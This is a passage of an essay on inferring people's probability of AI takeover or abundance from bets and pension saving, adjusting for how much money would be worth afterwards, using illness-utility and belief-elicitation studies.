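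People who expect transformative AI have discussed their pensions at length. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests estimating the chance that such AI will not have arrived by retirement and saving that percentage of the normal amount. The rule is about right if money will be useless afterwards. With logarithmic utility, someone who would normally save a sixth of her income and thinks AI is 50% likely to arrive by retirement should save 9.1%, while the rule gives 8.3%. The rule would be badly wrong for someone who expected to need her savings more after AI arrived. *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, on the same forum, describes an organisation whose staff don't save in pensions. One reply points out that people can withdraw the money early in an emergency and that retirement accounts have legal protections that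 ordinary savings lack. Outside these circles such behaviour seems rare. Briefly reports that 6% of the roughly 200 readers who answered a Business Insider newsletter question said they would stop saving and let AI handle the future, though they were not a random sample.

A small pension, like a low betting price, doesn't by itself show how likely someone thinks takeover or abundance is. Ann might save half the normal amount because she thinks there is a 50% chance that savings will be useless, or because she is nearly sure they will be somewhat less useful.

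### Illness and laboratory bonuses

Researchers have measured how the worth of money changes in some states that people do live through, such as illness. *What Good Is Wealth without Health?* (Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo, 2013) used surveys that followed older Americans over many years and treated reported happiness as a measure of utility. Falling ill reduced happiness more for people with high lifetime incomes than for people with low ones, which suggests that money does less for people when they are sick. A one-standard-deviation rise in the number of chronic diseases lowered the worth of extra consumption by 11%, with a margin of error from 2% to 17%.

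The w for such an illness is 0.89, so someone with a credence of 20% in it would pay 18 cents rather than 20 for a contract paying $1 if it happens, a difference few people would notice. This estimate can't be applied to takeover, because illness leaves shops, banks and courts as they were, and nobody can compare rich and poor survivors of a takeover. But in both cases, a bad state can make money less enjoyable even when income stays the same. The formula based on consumption leaves this out, so the estimate of w needs a further factor.

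Laboratory studies have tested whether people act on such differences. In Mariana Blanco and colleagues' *Belief elicitation in experiments* (2010), people earned money both by playing games and by guessing what the other player would do. A cautious player could insure herself by guessing the move that would cost her most in the game. Blanco and colleagues compared this with a design that removed the insurance by paying for either the game or the guess, chosen at random. They concluded that hedging is not a major problem unless the opportunity is very prominent, and found that many people hedged when the opportunity was easy to see and worth taking.

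Armantier and Treich's participants in Ouagadougou shifted their reports, but the worth of money to them must have changed only slightly. For a participant with logarithmic utility and a graduate's monthly salary to live on, the larger bonus, about a fifth of that salary, would have lowered w to 0.83, enough to move an honest report of 50% to 45%.

The random choice between payments doesn't help with takeover, because an experimenter can cancel a payment but can't cancel a takeover. The finding about prominence matters more, because the price formula assumes that Ann has thought about what a dollar would do for her after a takeover. If she hasn't, her price of 2.4 cents may mean that she thinks a takeover is 2.4% likely, and an observer who corrects for a w of 0.1 will overestimate her probability. This oversight seems unlikely for bets on extinction, because the first objection people raise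 is usually that no one could collect. It is a more serious worry for bets on economic growth, where a bettor might easily not consider that, if she won, growth would already have made her richer.

### What to ask a bettor

A researcher can ask Ann about each part of w separately. For each kind of takeover she thinks possible, the researcher needs to know how likely that kind is if a takeover happens, whether she could collect and keep the prize, how much she would have to live on compared with what she would have without a takeover, and whether she would enjoy the same spending as much.

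To find γ, the researcher can offer the respondent an imaginary coin toss that would either double her income for life or cut it, and ask what cut would make her indifferent to taking the toss. If she would risk losing up to half, γ is 1. If she would risk only a third, γ is 2. The researcher can then check these answers by asking directly what sum without a takeover would be as good as 100 dollars after one, at even odds. If her separate answers give a w of 0.115 and the direct question gives 0.1, the researcher can be fairly comfortable. If the direct question gives 0.01, one of her answers is careless, and it is worth finding out which.

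Ann isn't paid for any of these answers, and the first is a set of probabilities, such as the chance that a takeover would end in extinction. A researcher who distrusts her unpaid 20% therefore has similar reasons to distrust the first answer.

The inferred odds are inversely proportional to w, so if the estimate of w is twice its true value, the inferred odds will be half what they should be. The table starts from Ann's price of 2.4 cents and a best estimate of 0.1 for w.

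| How well the researcher knows w | Range of w | Credences that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 0.1 | 20% |
| Within a factor of two | 0.05 to 0.2 | 11% to 33% |
| Within a factor of three | 0.033 to 0.3 | 8% to 43% |
| Within a factor of eight | 0.0125 to 0.8 | 3% to 67% |

If a respondent could be wrong by a factor of two about each of her chance of collecting, the effect of her new income and how much she would enjoy spending it, the errors could multiply to a factor of eight. For abundance, she can at least look up her savings and make a sensible guess at which row of the table applies to her. For takeover, she has very little to go on, and only a careful respondent could honestly claim to know w within a factor of three.
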